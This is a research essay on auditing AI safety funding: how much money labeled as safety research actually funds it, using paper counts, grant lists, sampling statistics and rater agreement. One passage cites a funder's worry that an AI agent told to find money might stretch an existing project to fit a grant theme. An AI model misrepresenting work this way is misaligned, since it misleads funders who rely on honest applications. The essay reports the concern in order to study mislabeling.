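Some researchers think most useful safety work will inevitably also make AI more useful. Christiano expects this of further work on human feedback. He argues that a field that avoided anything of practical value would never learn to put its ideas into practice. If this view is right, an auditor who rejects every project with a commercial benefit will reject much of the best safety research.

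But the same argument could justify almost any project. Ren and colleagues reply that safety research should improve safety more than it improves other properties, which they call differential progress. A funder could apply this by estimating how much a project reduces risk, minus how much it increases risk by speeding up AI, compared with what would have happened without the money. This is the right question for deciding what to fund, because a project can sincerely aim at safety and still do more harm than good. It is a poor basis for an audit, though, because the answer depends on guesses about what others would have done and how bad it is for powerful AI to arrive a week earlier. In the ChatGPT dispute, two well-informed people who largely agreed about the investment still gave estimates ranging from one week to sixteen.

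Fractional counting is easier to check. NIH did something similar when it set how much of a mixed project's cost could come from AIDS funds. If a $1 million AI project spends 60% of its staff time on detecting deception and 40% on making the model faster, an auditor could count $600,000 as safety research. This works when a project has separate parts. If a single training method makes a model both safer and more useful, any split of the cost, such as 50%, would be arbitrary.

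An auditor could report dual-use projects separately. Suppose a $10 million portfolio has $4 million of clear safety research, $1 million of clear capabilities research and $5 million of dual-use work that can't be divided between the two. Its safety content is 40% if none of the dual-use money counts, 65% if half does and 90% if all of it does. Publishing only the 65% would hide that half the portfolio is in dispute.

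## What do counts of published papers show?

Papers are the easiest evidence of AI safety research for outsiders to collect, because anyone can read their titles and abstracts, and many name their funders. In two recent counts, safety's share of papers at leading conferences has grown more than tenfold since 2020. These counts measure safety research as a share of all AI research. They are much less useful for estimating how much of the work funded as safety research is actually safety research, mainly because they start from conference proceedings rather than a funder's grants.

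### How to count safety papers

A count depends first on where the researchers look. Leading conferences publish full lists of accepted papers, so other people can easily repeat the work. However, Silva and Oduro counted only the main tracks of their ten conferences, which left out workshops and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a researcher might well publish a new safety test. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* draws on a collection of hundreds of millions of articles, but covers only those with English titles and abstracts.

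The simplest way to pick out safety papers is by keyword. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) searched papers on generative AI for words such as "safety" and "alignment", but also "control", "testing" and "evaluation", which appear in all kinds of machine-learning papers. About half of the 9,439 papers matched. A language model then rejected around two-thirds of the matches, leaving 1,178. Roytburg and Miller also searched by keyword before filtering, with 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics. Filtering can remove false matches, but it can't recover papers that use none of the keywords.

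CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* notes that grouping papers by what they cite brings in relevant work that uses different vocabulary, although the groups don't correspond neatly to topics. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database whose creator began with about 350 known safety papers and collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about safety. This method favors the literature that the first 350 papers belong to and misses most blog posts.

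*How we define AI safety* describes how ETO trained its own classifier. Staff first labeled a set of articles by hand. They then wrote simple rules for recognizing safety research and kept those for which at least 74% of the articles picked out were about safety. They used these rules to roughly label a much larger set and trained the classifier on it. Some of the rules they considered used an article's publication year. If staff kept any of those, the classifier would be more likely to label a recent article as safety research, and some of the growth it measured would come from this bias rather than from an increase in safety research.

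Most new counts use a language model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro preferred this to keyword searches because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images, and "bias" can be a statistical term. Researchers still have to give the model a definition of AI safety research.

### Growth since 2019

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes a public tracker of three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026, and classified 2,328 (4.2%) as safety research. The 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences show nearly the same trend:

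| Year | Safety papers, conference tracker | Safety papers, Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%) | not covered |

The two counts are not fully independent, so their close match is weaker evidence that they are accurate. About 59% of the papers Silva and Oduro counted come from the same three conferences, both teams used DeepSeek models, and both sorted papers into nearly the same four classes. Anything their shared definition misses would affect both counts.

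ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research, and warned that some were false positives. Its definition of safety is much broader, but so is the body of AI research it used as the total, which includes ordinary journals as well as the leading conferences.

Renaming old work could explain some of this growth, but it would not on its own explain the change in topics. In Silva and Oduro's data, more than half of the safety papers from 2020 were about understanding how models work, and another 18% were about agent foundations, the abstract theory of how an ideal agent would reason. By 2025, almost none were about agent foundations, and 60% were about attacking, defending, constraining or testing models. Much of that research concerns chatbots, which few people were studying in 2020. The 2020 percentages are rough because they come from only 34 papers.

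### The papers that failed a second reading

After the first screening, Silva and Oduro had a model reread each candidate paper and score how central safety was to it. A paper scored 1 if safety was a side note, 2 if it was as important as another goal, and 3 if it was the main goal. They dropped the 31% of papers that scored 1, which left 2,182 of the 3,172 candidates.

The 31% rejection rate depends on how lenient the first screening was, so it shouldn't be reported as the share of safety papers that are mislabeled. The screening was lenient on purpose, because the second reading could remove a bad candidate but couldn't recover a lost one. With stricter screening instructions, fewer papers would have failed the second reading, even if the papers themselves were the same. The safety label also came from the first model, and the researchers who wrote the 990 rejected papers may never have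 used it.

The 31% figure is not an upper limit either. The second model could flag a paper as belonging in a different class, but the flag had no effect, so a misfiled paper could remain in the wrong class.

The change over time is more useful. Each year, the share of papers that passed the second reading was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the first. This means that at most about a quarter of the candidates passed the second reading in 2020, when the final share was 0.5%, and roughly four-fifths did in 2025, when it was 6.4%. If the growth had come mostly from researchers adding a sentence about safety to unrelated work, papers that mention safety only in passing should have become more common among the candidates, but they became much rarer. This is decent evidence against that kind of relabeling. It doesn't rule out more thorough relabeling, because a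 paper would pass if a researcher rewrote its whole abstract around safety.

### Which topics dominate

Interpretability is the largest topic in both counts. The topics most closely tied to catastrophe are among the smallest:

| Topic | Conference tracker (2,328 papers) | Silva and Oduro (2,182 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
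| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control (limiting what a misaligned model could do) | 9 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |

The last four topics make up 4.3% of the tracker's safety papers and 1.3% of Silva and Oduro's. Part of the difference may be that only Silva and Oduro had a category for general tests of harm and trustworthiness. The tracker's model might have classified some of the 91 papers in that category under dangerous capabilities.

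A donor who mainly fears losing control of AI could reasonably find these numbers discouraging. But conference proceedings probably make research on that risk look rarer than it is. The tracker's creators point out that much safety research appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. A small, young topic like control may depend on those outlets more than interpretability does.

### Who the authors thank

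Many papers name their funders in the acknowledgments, so outsiders can connect research to money without seeing grant records. The tracker searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organizations, fellowship programs and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a confirmed connection. Open Philanthropy was the philanthropic funder credited most often, in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute.

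Such connections have become less common as the number of papers has grown. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had one, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the team could retrieve. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would add only a percentage point or two. Most of the recent growth therefore seems to come from people outside the established safety field. ETO's *AI safety* data also show fast growth outside the United States, the field's center. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles under ETO's broad definition grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India.

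None of this proves that the newcomers relabeled their work. If anything, authors without a safety grant had less reason to use the label. Many probably took up safety because language models had become their field's main subject, and a university group can attack a small model or examine its internals without a special grant. Some may have had safety money from a government or company that wasn't on the tracker's list. Relabeling is still possible, because authors might use safety vocabulary to please reviewers or prepare for a later grant application, and failed applications don't appear in acknowledgments. To find out, someone would have to compare the papers with the same authors' earlier work.

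The search also started from the wrong set of papers for auditing a funder. The team looked for funders only in papers that the model had already classified as safety research. An auditor needs to start with every paper that credits a funder's safety grants and count how many are about safety. The 120 safety papers would be 92% of Open Philanthropy's published output at these conferences if its safety grants appeared in 130 of the 55,794 papers, but only 50% if they appeared in 240, and the tracker's data fit either case. Most of the papers are public, so a larger search would be fairly easy, and it would measure a funder's safety content better than another year of conference totals.

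### Safety's share of company research

AI companies choose what to publish, so counts of their papers are harder to interpret. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Between January 2020 and March 2025, safety and reliability accounted for 255 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI, or about one in six, and 438 of the universities' 3,578, or about one in eight. Both figures include work on privacy, bias and ordinary reliability, which a narrower definition of safety would exclude.

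Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to compare three companies using only the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. A Google model estimated the probability that each title was about safety, and Finke rounded the result to yes or no. The share classed as safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

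The fall at Anthropic may not be real. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How much of AI labs' research is safety* pointed out that Finke's software seemed to have missed the company's separate alignment blog, and listed fifteen posts that appeared only there. It can also be hard to tell from a title that a post is about safety, as with two of the fifteen, "Subliminal Learning" and "Putting up Bumpers". Rounding adds another error. If ten titles each have a 40% chance of being about safety, the method counts none of them, although about four probably are.

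Google DeepMind's share is hard to compare with the others because the company also publishes a lot of natural science research, which lowers safety's share even if its language-model teams do as much safety work as anyone else's. Finke also compared DeepMind's index of papers with the other companies' blogs, where a post has to be interesting enough for the front of a website. Finke acknowledged this problem and suggested counting preprints instead.

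Another commenter pointed out that companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models, a larger problem that counting preprints would not solve. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, and publishes 15 of each. Safety would be half of its published research but a fifth of all its research. Safety's share of published papers could also rise while safety work stayed the same, if companies held back capabilities papers first. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

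Companies also keep some safety research private. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) suggest several reasons: publishing a defense can help attackers get around it, publishing a method that makes models both safer and more useful can help competitors, and sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, none of them on control. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving training on human feedback, which is now also a standard part of product development.

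### What a paper leaves out

A count of papers gives a student's summer project the same weight as the only paper from a large, expensive laboratory. As with NIH's AIDS grants, a share by number can differ a lot from a share by money, and the gap could be even wider for papers, because some grants produce dozens and others none. If a paper lists Open Philanthropy, a government agency and a company as funders, each of them can claim it, and acknowledgments seldom include how much each one paid. Strauss and colleagues could divide a paper among its authors, but there is no equivalent way to divide it among its funders.

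Papers also lag behind funding. Those at the 2026 conferences mostly report work that began in 2025 or earlier, so they show little about the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. If some of that money goes to mislabeled projects, conference papers may not show it until 2027 or 2028.

The abstract is a weak guide to a project's aim, because authors write it to get past reviewers, yet it is often all that the classifier reads. In Silva and Oduro's final set of safety papers, 37% of the abstracts describe no harm, so a reader has to guess which risk the work is meant to reduce. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an early catalog, instead considered whether concern about very powerful AI had motivated the research. A commenter worried that this would favor papers from organizations already known for safety, since outsiders can seldom see researchers'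 motives directly.

The creator of the Claude-read database thinks that most of its nearly 4,000 papers are not substantive, and that many academics write them to build careers rather than to make AI less dangerous. This is one newcomer's impression, and a weak paper on deception is still about a safety topic. But a career-minded author has a reason to mention safety in the abstract if reviewers like it, even if it wasn't part of the original plan. An auditor needs the grant proposal, not just the paper, to check whether it was.

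## What do grant records show?

Funders rarely publish the proposals they accept, but many publish lists of their grants, with a title, a recipient, an amount and sometimes an abstract. An auditor can use these lists to start from grants instead of papers. Nobody appears to have published a formal project-by-project audit of an AI safety portfolio, as GAO did for nanotechnology. The nearest substitutes are a random sample of US government awards, some quick categorizations of philanthropic grants, and a forum argument about six papers. Only the forum argument included a figure for the mislabeled share.

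### A sample of US computing grants

In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, estimates how much of NSF's AI money supported "trustworthy AI" in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Its researchers searched the awards of NSF's computing directorate for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". To catch nearly every AI grant, they accepted a search that also returned many grants on other subjects. It produced about 5,000 awards, or about 1,000 a year. They read the titles and abstracts of 500 awards, 100 drawn at random from each year.

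The researchers gave each grant a primary research direction and some a second or third. Four directions counted as trustworthy AI: interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy. Grants to make AI better at tasks counted as capabilities, as did grants for shared resources such as university computing clusters. Grants that used existing AI methods in another field, such as climatology, counted as applications. The researchers then dropped the grants that had nothing to do with AI.

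Between 10% and 15% of each year's AI funding went to projects primarily about trustworthy AI. Over the five years, about 18% went to projects with at least a partial focus on it. Robustness received about 6% a year, and interpretability and fairness each received about 2%.

These figures are safety's share of all AI research money, under a broad definition that includes fairness and privacy. Without those two topics, the share would be about 8%. The researchers sorted every AI grant in the sample, whatever its label, so the figures don't measure how much of the work that NSF labeled as safety research deserved the label.

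The study suggests that labels miss a lot of real work. NSF's dedicated programs, such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and another on fairness, came to around $20 million a year, or about 2.5% of its nearly $800 million for AI. If at least 10% of the money supported trustworthy AI, at least three-quarters of that funding was outside the dedicated programs. The comparison is rough because the $800 million covers all of NSF and the sample covers only the computing directorate.

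### What a sample of 100 can detect

The Federation of American Scientists reported no clear trend in the overall share and no dramatic shifts, but a sample of 100 grants a year could easily have missed a smaller shift. The 95% margin of error for a share p in a sample of n is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is 12.5% and n is 100, the margin is about 6.5 percentage points, so the true share for that year could be from 6% to 19%.

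Comparing two years is harder, because both estimates have errors. Two samples of 100 have to differ by about 9 points before the difference passes the conventional test for statistical significance. The chance of passing depends on how large the real change was:

| Real change between two years | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 19% |
| 10% to 20% | 51% |
| 10% to 25% | 80% |

So if NSF had raised the share by half, the study would probably not have detected the increase. It would have had about a 50% chance of detecting a doubling.

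These calculations understate the margin of error. Each yearly sample contained fewer than 100 AI grants, because the researchers discarded grants that weren't for AI. With 60 left, the margin would be 8.4 points. The study also measured shares of money, so a few large grants can change the result substantially. If the standard deviation of grant sizes equals their average, a margin of 6.5 points grows to about 9. The five-year average is more precise, with a margin of about 3 points for 500 grants, or somewhat more after excluding the discarded ones.

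The only trend the study reports is growth in privacy research. Its share of AI money rises from 0.1% in 2018 to about 5% in 2022 in the summary, but from under 1% to over 6% in the findings. If privacy research accounted for one grant in the first sample and six in the last, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. If it accounted for none in the first sample, the figure would be 3%. The growth may well be real, but it is the most striking of several series the researchers looked at, which makes it the most likely to be a fluke.

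A larger sample would not fix every problem. The researchers warned that their figures depend heavily on individual judgments, which they based only on abstracts. They also recommended that NSF consider asking every AI applicant to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and suggested that reviewers could favor proposals with such benefits. That might improve some projects, but like the required "Safety Plan," it would put the funder's vocabulary into nearly every proposal, so a later study could report growth in trustworthy AI research that had not happened.

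### Eleven grants under two definitions

The first awards of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program are a better test of labels because all eleven carry a safety label. NSF published a summary of each, usually a sentence or two. The table uses ETO's broad definition and Silva and Oduro's narrow one. It only illustrates how the count works, and someone with the full proposals might change several answers.

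| Recipient | Subject, from NSF's summary | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike what a system learned from | Yes | No |
| Princeton | Monitoring robots and cars, and intervening when needed | Yes | No |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Controlling and stress-testing power systems | Probably | No |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning | Yes | Probably not |
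| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning under precise safety constraints | Yes | Probably not |
| Harvard | Assurance that generative AI keeps to its intended behavior | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Helping autonomous systems adapt to unexpected changes | Probably | No |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Trading off safety risks against learning in unknown settings | Yes | No |
| Virginia | Stress-testing and repairing self-driving software | Yes | No |
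| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Assessing the safety of autonomous systems | Yes | No |
| UCLA, Illinois | Checking and enforcing limits on what AI generates | Yes | Probably |

Under the broad definition, nine to eleven of the projects are safety research, so at most 18% are mislabeled. Under the narrow definition, only one or two are safety research, so 82% to 91% are mislabeled. The announcement gives no amounts for individual projects, but the program capped each at $1.5 million, so the Harvard and UCLA projects together received at most 28% of the $10.9 million.

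The narrow count is harsh on researchers who did what NSF asked. The call was for general principles that would go beyond specific problems and apply to state-of-the-art learning systems. A method developed on a robot could meet that requirement, but a one-sentence summary would not show whether it did. For instance, the Illinois summary is mostly about adaptation, which sounds like capabilities research, but the project's title is "Guaranteed Tubes for Safe Learning across Autonomy Architectures".

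The awards seem narrower than the call on misalignment and interpretability. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", a fair description of misalignment, among the behaviors to prevent, and said that some projects might need to inspect a model's internal logic. Only the Harvard and UCLA award summaries mention anything close to misalignment, and none of the summaries mentions interpretability. Perhaps few people proposed such work because the program's name suggests control engineering, but outsiders can't check this because NSF doesn't publish rejected proposals.

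### Philanthropic grant lists

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts grants from Open Philanthropy's public database by topic. It covers grants filed under potential risks from advanced AI, except those about policy, and took someone outside the organization a few hours. Technical safety grants came to $28 million in 2024, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, mostly through the call for benchmarks of AI agents. Excluding evaluations, the total fell 83% in two years, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million for 2024.

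This analysis has the right denominator for an audit because it covers only money labeled as safety funding. But it sorts that money by topic without testing whether each grant funds safety research. At least 68% of the 2024 money would count as mislabeled if evaluations aren't safety work, and possibly almost none if they are. The analyst criticized the funding priorities, arguing that evaluations might show when dangerous systems arrive without preventing anyone from building them or prompting anyone to act.

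The analyst usually classified grants by name alone and acknowledged errors. A name is especially uninformative when the grant supports a whole organization. The fall since 2022 is also uncertain, because funders sometimes add grants to their databases long after awarding them, which makes recent years look low. Coefficient Giving later reported that its 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding were $168 million, six times the analyst's figure. The two totals cover different things, but a gap that large is a reason not to treat the database as complete.

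A similar breakdown covers the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants, which gave $34.2 million to 89 organizations. The analyst assigned each organization to one or two causes based on its website. For organizations with two causes, the analyst calculated a minimum for each cause that excluded the money and a maximum that counted all of it. AI received between 82% and 89% of the total, or $29.4 million at the midpoint, and biosecurity received about $2.6 million.

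That measures how much of a general fund goes to AI, which is neither of the two rates. Much of the AI money is probably not for research. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, as well as AI healthcare technology, among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor. An auditor would have to separate spending on these from safety research before calculating either rate.

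The analyst considered only the organizations' work from the last two years, partly because many earlier grantees had recently moved mainly into AI. A website can't show whether these grantees had changed their work or only how they described it, and the analyst did not try to find out.

Open Philanthropy's critics have also argued over individual grants. *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?* (2024) discussed a grant to an MIT research group that studies, among other things, the economics of AI. The critic thought the group's papers had little to do with extreme risks. One reply was that a model of computer vision costs helps forecast AI progress, which many people in the field count as safety work.

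Another defender said that these were not AI safety grants. The critic answered that Open Philanthropy had filed them under risks from advanced AI, and thought this was enough to count them as safety grants. Both could be right, as with the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants. The defender also objected that the money would be spent over several years, so the critic was judging papers the grants hadn't funded. The critic conceded this in part, but thought a group's old papers still gave some indication of what its new ones would be like.

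### The grants that are missing from the lists

Since then, grants have grown much faster than the public records of them. In the fall, Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed 75 grants for 2026, worth $240.6 million, although the organization had committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding such projects, found that the database was missing the $160 million grant to Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a safety research group.

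A few missing grants this large can determine an audit's result. Suppose an auditor judged 10% of the listed $240.6 million to be mislabeled. Adding a single $160 million grant would change the figure to 6% if that grant was judged correctly labeled, and to 46% if it was judged mislabeled. The records also change, so it helps to save a copy before auditing them. In the two weeks before October 1, the 2025 total for another of Coefficient Giving's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants.

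Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page recruiting fellows for a research training program. That is about 43% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year, if the two figures use the same accounting.

*A Call for AI Safety Research*, through which Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in early 2025, would suit an audit well because it names the research areas the funder wanted. An auditor could compare each resulting grant with that list instead of imposing an outside definition. Open Philanthropy also invited applications from people who had barely thought about these topics, noting that many researchers had already switched to safety and done good work. Comparing the newcomers' later papers with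 their proposals would show how many switched.

Other funders publish less. By November 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had not released a list of the AI resilience grants it was finalizing in June. Schmidt Sciences, which gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025, had closed three calls for safety research but had not announced any winners. It had renamed its program from "AI Safety Science" to "Science of Trustworthy AI", so a search for "safety" could now miss it. The chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This would be harder to audit than cash, because one cluster can serve many projects and Nvidia sets the price of its own chips.

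The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project may be the most practical government portfolio to audit because one team could read all of its first 60 grants in full.

Company-backed funds can be small enough to check by hand. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists eleven projects that shared more than $5 million. The forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, paid for the fund together with several philanthropists. Going by titles alone, seven projects clearly concern misuse of AI, misbehavior by AI systems or oversight of them, and would fit even a fairly narrow definition of safety research. One example is Apollo Research's project on monitors for scheming agents.

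The other four grants are harder to judge. The California Institute of Technology won a grant for "AI-driven Detection of Protein Mimetic Biothreats", which may use AI for biosecurity rather than study AI's own risks, unless the threats are ones AI helps to design. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools, which could measure how much AI helps attackers or how much it helps employees. One of the remaining two is about benchmarks for AI-designed experiments, and the other is about sanctions among groups of AI agents. A reader with the proposals could probably settle all four in an afternoon. The forum has announced no new grantees since December 2025, and the fund appears to be winding down.

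Grant lists also leave out failed applicants, among whom relabeling may be more common. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, a funder of research on corrigibility (getting AI systems to accept correction) treats prose that sounds machine-written as a red flag, partly because an applicant may have told an AI agent to find money, and the agent may be stretching an existing project to fit the theme. The funder admits that this rule hurts talented outsiders who can't write a persuasive application. Even a specialist can't tell whether some proposals are very promising or a trick. If funders catch most of the tricks, the mislabeled share of their grants could be low even if many applicants try. No funder seems to have published a count of these attempts.

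### Six papers from Anthropic's fellows

The only direct count of the mislabeled share comes from a 2025 online argument over Anthropic's Fellows program. Anthropic had announced the program as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on "AI safety research". When an Anthropic employee encouraged people to apply, a critic replied that two papers from the latest round were not about AI safety.

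One was *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. Its four kinds of task include counting problems with distracting details, logical deduction and a set on advanced AI risks. The critic acknowledged that the paper had a section on alignment, with a test of self-preservation, but thought most of the paper was about something else.

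The critic objected more strongly to the other paper, "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models", which presents a way to train models on tasks for which nobody has supplied correct answers. This looked like a method for building better AI, and the researchers had tested it partly on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues found to track general capability. A possible defense was that the method helps people supervise AI systems whose work they can't check. The critic answered that the method rewards a model for giving answers that are consistent with one another, which a model with bad values can also do.

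A defender declined to argue about the papers directly and said the ratio would be acceptable even if one of the six projects had not ended up mainly about safety and another was dual-use. Research often departs from its plan, and the work on inverse scaling had grown out of an older safety project. The defender asked whether the fellows should have thrown away months of results because the most interesting ones weren't about safety. Later the defender counted at least four of the six projects, and more likely "around 5.25", as safety research.

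The mislabeled share is 33% by the critic's count and 12.5% by the defender's best guess. Neither figure is strong evidence about other rounds of the program, let alone other funders. If the six papers were a random sample from a larger body of work, finding two mislabeled would be compatible with a true share from 4% to 78%. Some of the participants knew the researchers personally, which gave them useful information but made them poor judges for an audit.

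The critic and the defender also used different tests. The critic judged each finished paper by its main topic, while the defender judged it by what the researchers had been aiming at. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* could fail the first test and pass the second even if both sides read it correctly. An auditor who defines safety research by its aim would use the defender's test, but would need the original project plans to apply it, and the two sides argued without them.

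## How can an auditor estimate the mislabeled share from grant texts?

An auditor who can get the grant proposals, or at least the abstracts, can avoid most of the problems in the argument over the Anthropic fellows' papers by following a fixed procedure:

1. List every grant that carries the safety label, with its amount.
2. Draw a sample in which larger grants are more likely to appear.
3. Remove names and program labels from the texts.
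4. Have two experts classify each text separately, using a written rubric.
5. Measure how far the experts agree beyond chance.
6. If there are too many grants to read, train or prompt a classifier on some of the experts' codes and test it on the rest.
7. Correct the classifier's count for its errors.
8. Weight the result by money.

Researchers have tried most of these steps on climate aid or on AI safety texts, and their results show where an audit is likely to go wrong.

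### Drawing and reading the sample

The auditor should get the list of grants from the funder, because a public database can omit the largest grants, as Coefficient Giving's did. The sample should also account for grant size. Suppose a funder has $200 million in safety grants, made up of 20 grants of $5 million each and 980 of about $100,000 each. A simple random sample of 100 would contain about two of the large grants, although they account for half the money. If the auditor instead picks dollars at random and reads the grant each dollar belongs to, about half the picks will land on large grants. Financial auditors check invoices this way. In this example, the auditor might instead read all 20 large grants and draw 80 from the rest.

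Suppose 17 of the large grants and 60 of the 80 small ones are safety research. The large ones contribute $85 million and the small ones an estimated $75 million (75% of $100 million), so safety research receives about $160 million, or 80% of the money. It makes up about 75% of grants by number. Dividing the 77 safety grants by the 100 grants the auditor read would give 77%, which matches neither share because large grants are overrepresented in the sample.

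Before the experts see a text, someone else should remove the names of the researchers, their institutions, the funder and the program. For NSF's program on safe learning-enabled systems, that would mean deleting "SLES" from the titles and the heading "Safety Plan", but leaving the plan itself. Mixing in similar machine-learning grants that have no safety label also keeps the experts from assuming that everything they read was meant to be safety research. Blinding is never complete, because a specialist may recognize a project from its method and a language model may have been trained on the announcement. If the experts note which grants they recognized, the auditor can check whether they judged those more favorably.

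The rubric turns a definition into questions with short answers, such as which harm the project addresses and whether reducing that harm is its main aim. For each answer, the expert quotes the sentence that supports it and records their confidence. "Unclear" has to be an option, as it was in the Michaelowas' review of climate aid, because forcing a "yes" or "no" would hide the uncertainty when a text is vague.

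### How much do careful readers agree?

Two coders will often agree by chance, especially if most grants belong to one category. If each coder labels 80% of the grants as safety research, they would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5.

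The two language models that Silva and Oduro used agreed 85% of the time on how central safety or ethics was to a paper, but their kappa was only 0.46 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.61). Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which was high because most papers passed. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided categories, was 0.79.

The low kappa still matters because the second model seems to have passed most of the papers the two disagreed on. The first model passed 77% of the papers, and the published figures imply that the second would have passed about 90%. In an audit, a gap like that would put the mislabeled share at about 10% or 23%, depending on the model used. One of the researchers reviewed 34 of the disagreements and sided with the first model in 29. That supports the stricter model's judgments, but a single reviewer can't show how much people would agree with one another.

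Human experts can disagree even more when they judge proposals. For a test of research judgment described in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals written by a language model. Four researchers gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5. When they worked alone, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the others' preferences only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments held with strong confidence, but those were fewer than a fifth of the judgments, and agreement over the whole set did not improve.

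The final test consists of 92 pairs for which one researcher was confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would match these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60%. The other models did not score clearly better than guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

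TASTE tests whether models can pick the better of two safety proposals, not whether they can recognize safety research. Recognizing the topic seems much easier, since Silva and Oduro's two models agreed closely when they sorted papers into broad classes. An auditor needs to know whether reducing risk is a project's main aim, which is probably harder to judge than its topic but easier than its quality.

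Still, the experts' reasons for disagreeing are useful to an auditor. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A short discussion can fix both problems. Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, accounted for 23%, and different weights for importance, novelty and feasibility for another 21%. An audit rubric can leave out novelty and feasibility, but experts will still have to predict how well a technique will work if they must decide whether research on today's robots will help to control far more capable systems.

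A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The calculation matches the schedule, which allowed 90 minutes of reading and an hour of discussion for every fifteen proposals. An auditor can spend more time on a $5 million grant. But an auditor can't copy the filtering that raised agreement to 77% by discarding pairs that divided experts, because grants that divide experts are still part of the portfolio.

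### Correcting a classifier's errors

A classifier makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of true safety grants that it classes as safety, and its specificity is the share of other grants that it correctly rejects. Let *p* be the true share of safety grants, *m* the share that the classifier reports, *s* its sensitivity and *f* its specificity. The reported share consists of true safety grants that the classifier accepts and other grants that it accepts by mistake:

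m = s·p + (1 − f)(1 − p)

Multiplying out gives m = p(s + f − 1) + 1 − f, and solving for the true share gives:

p = (m + f − 1) / (s + f − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

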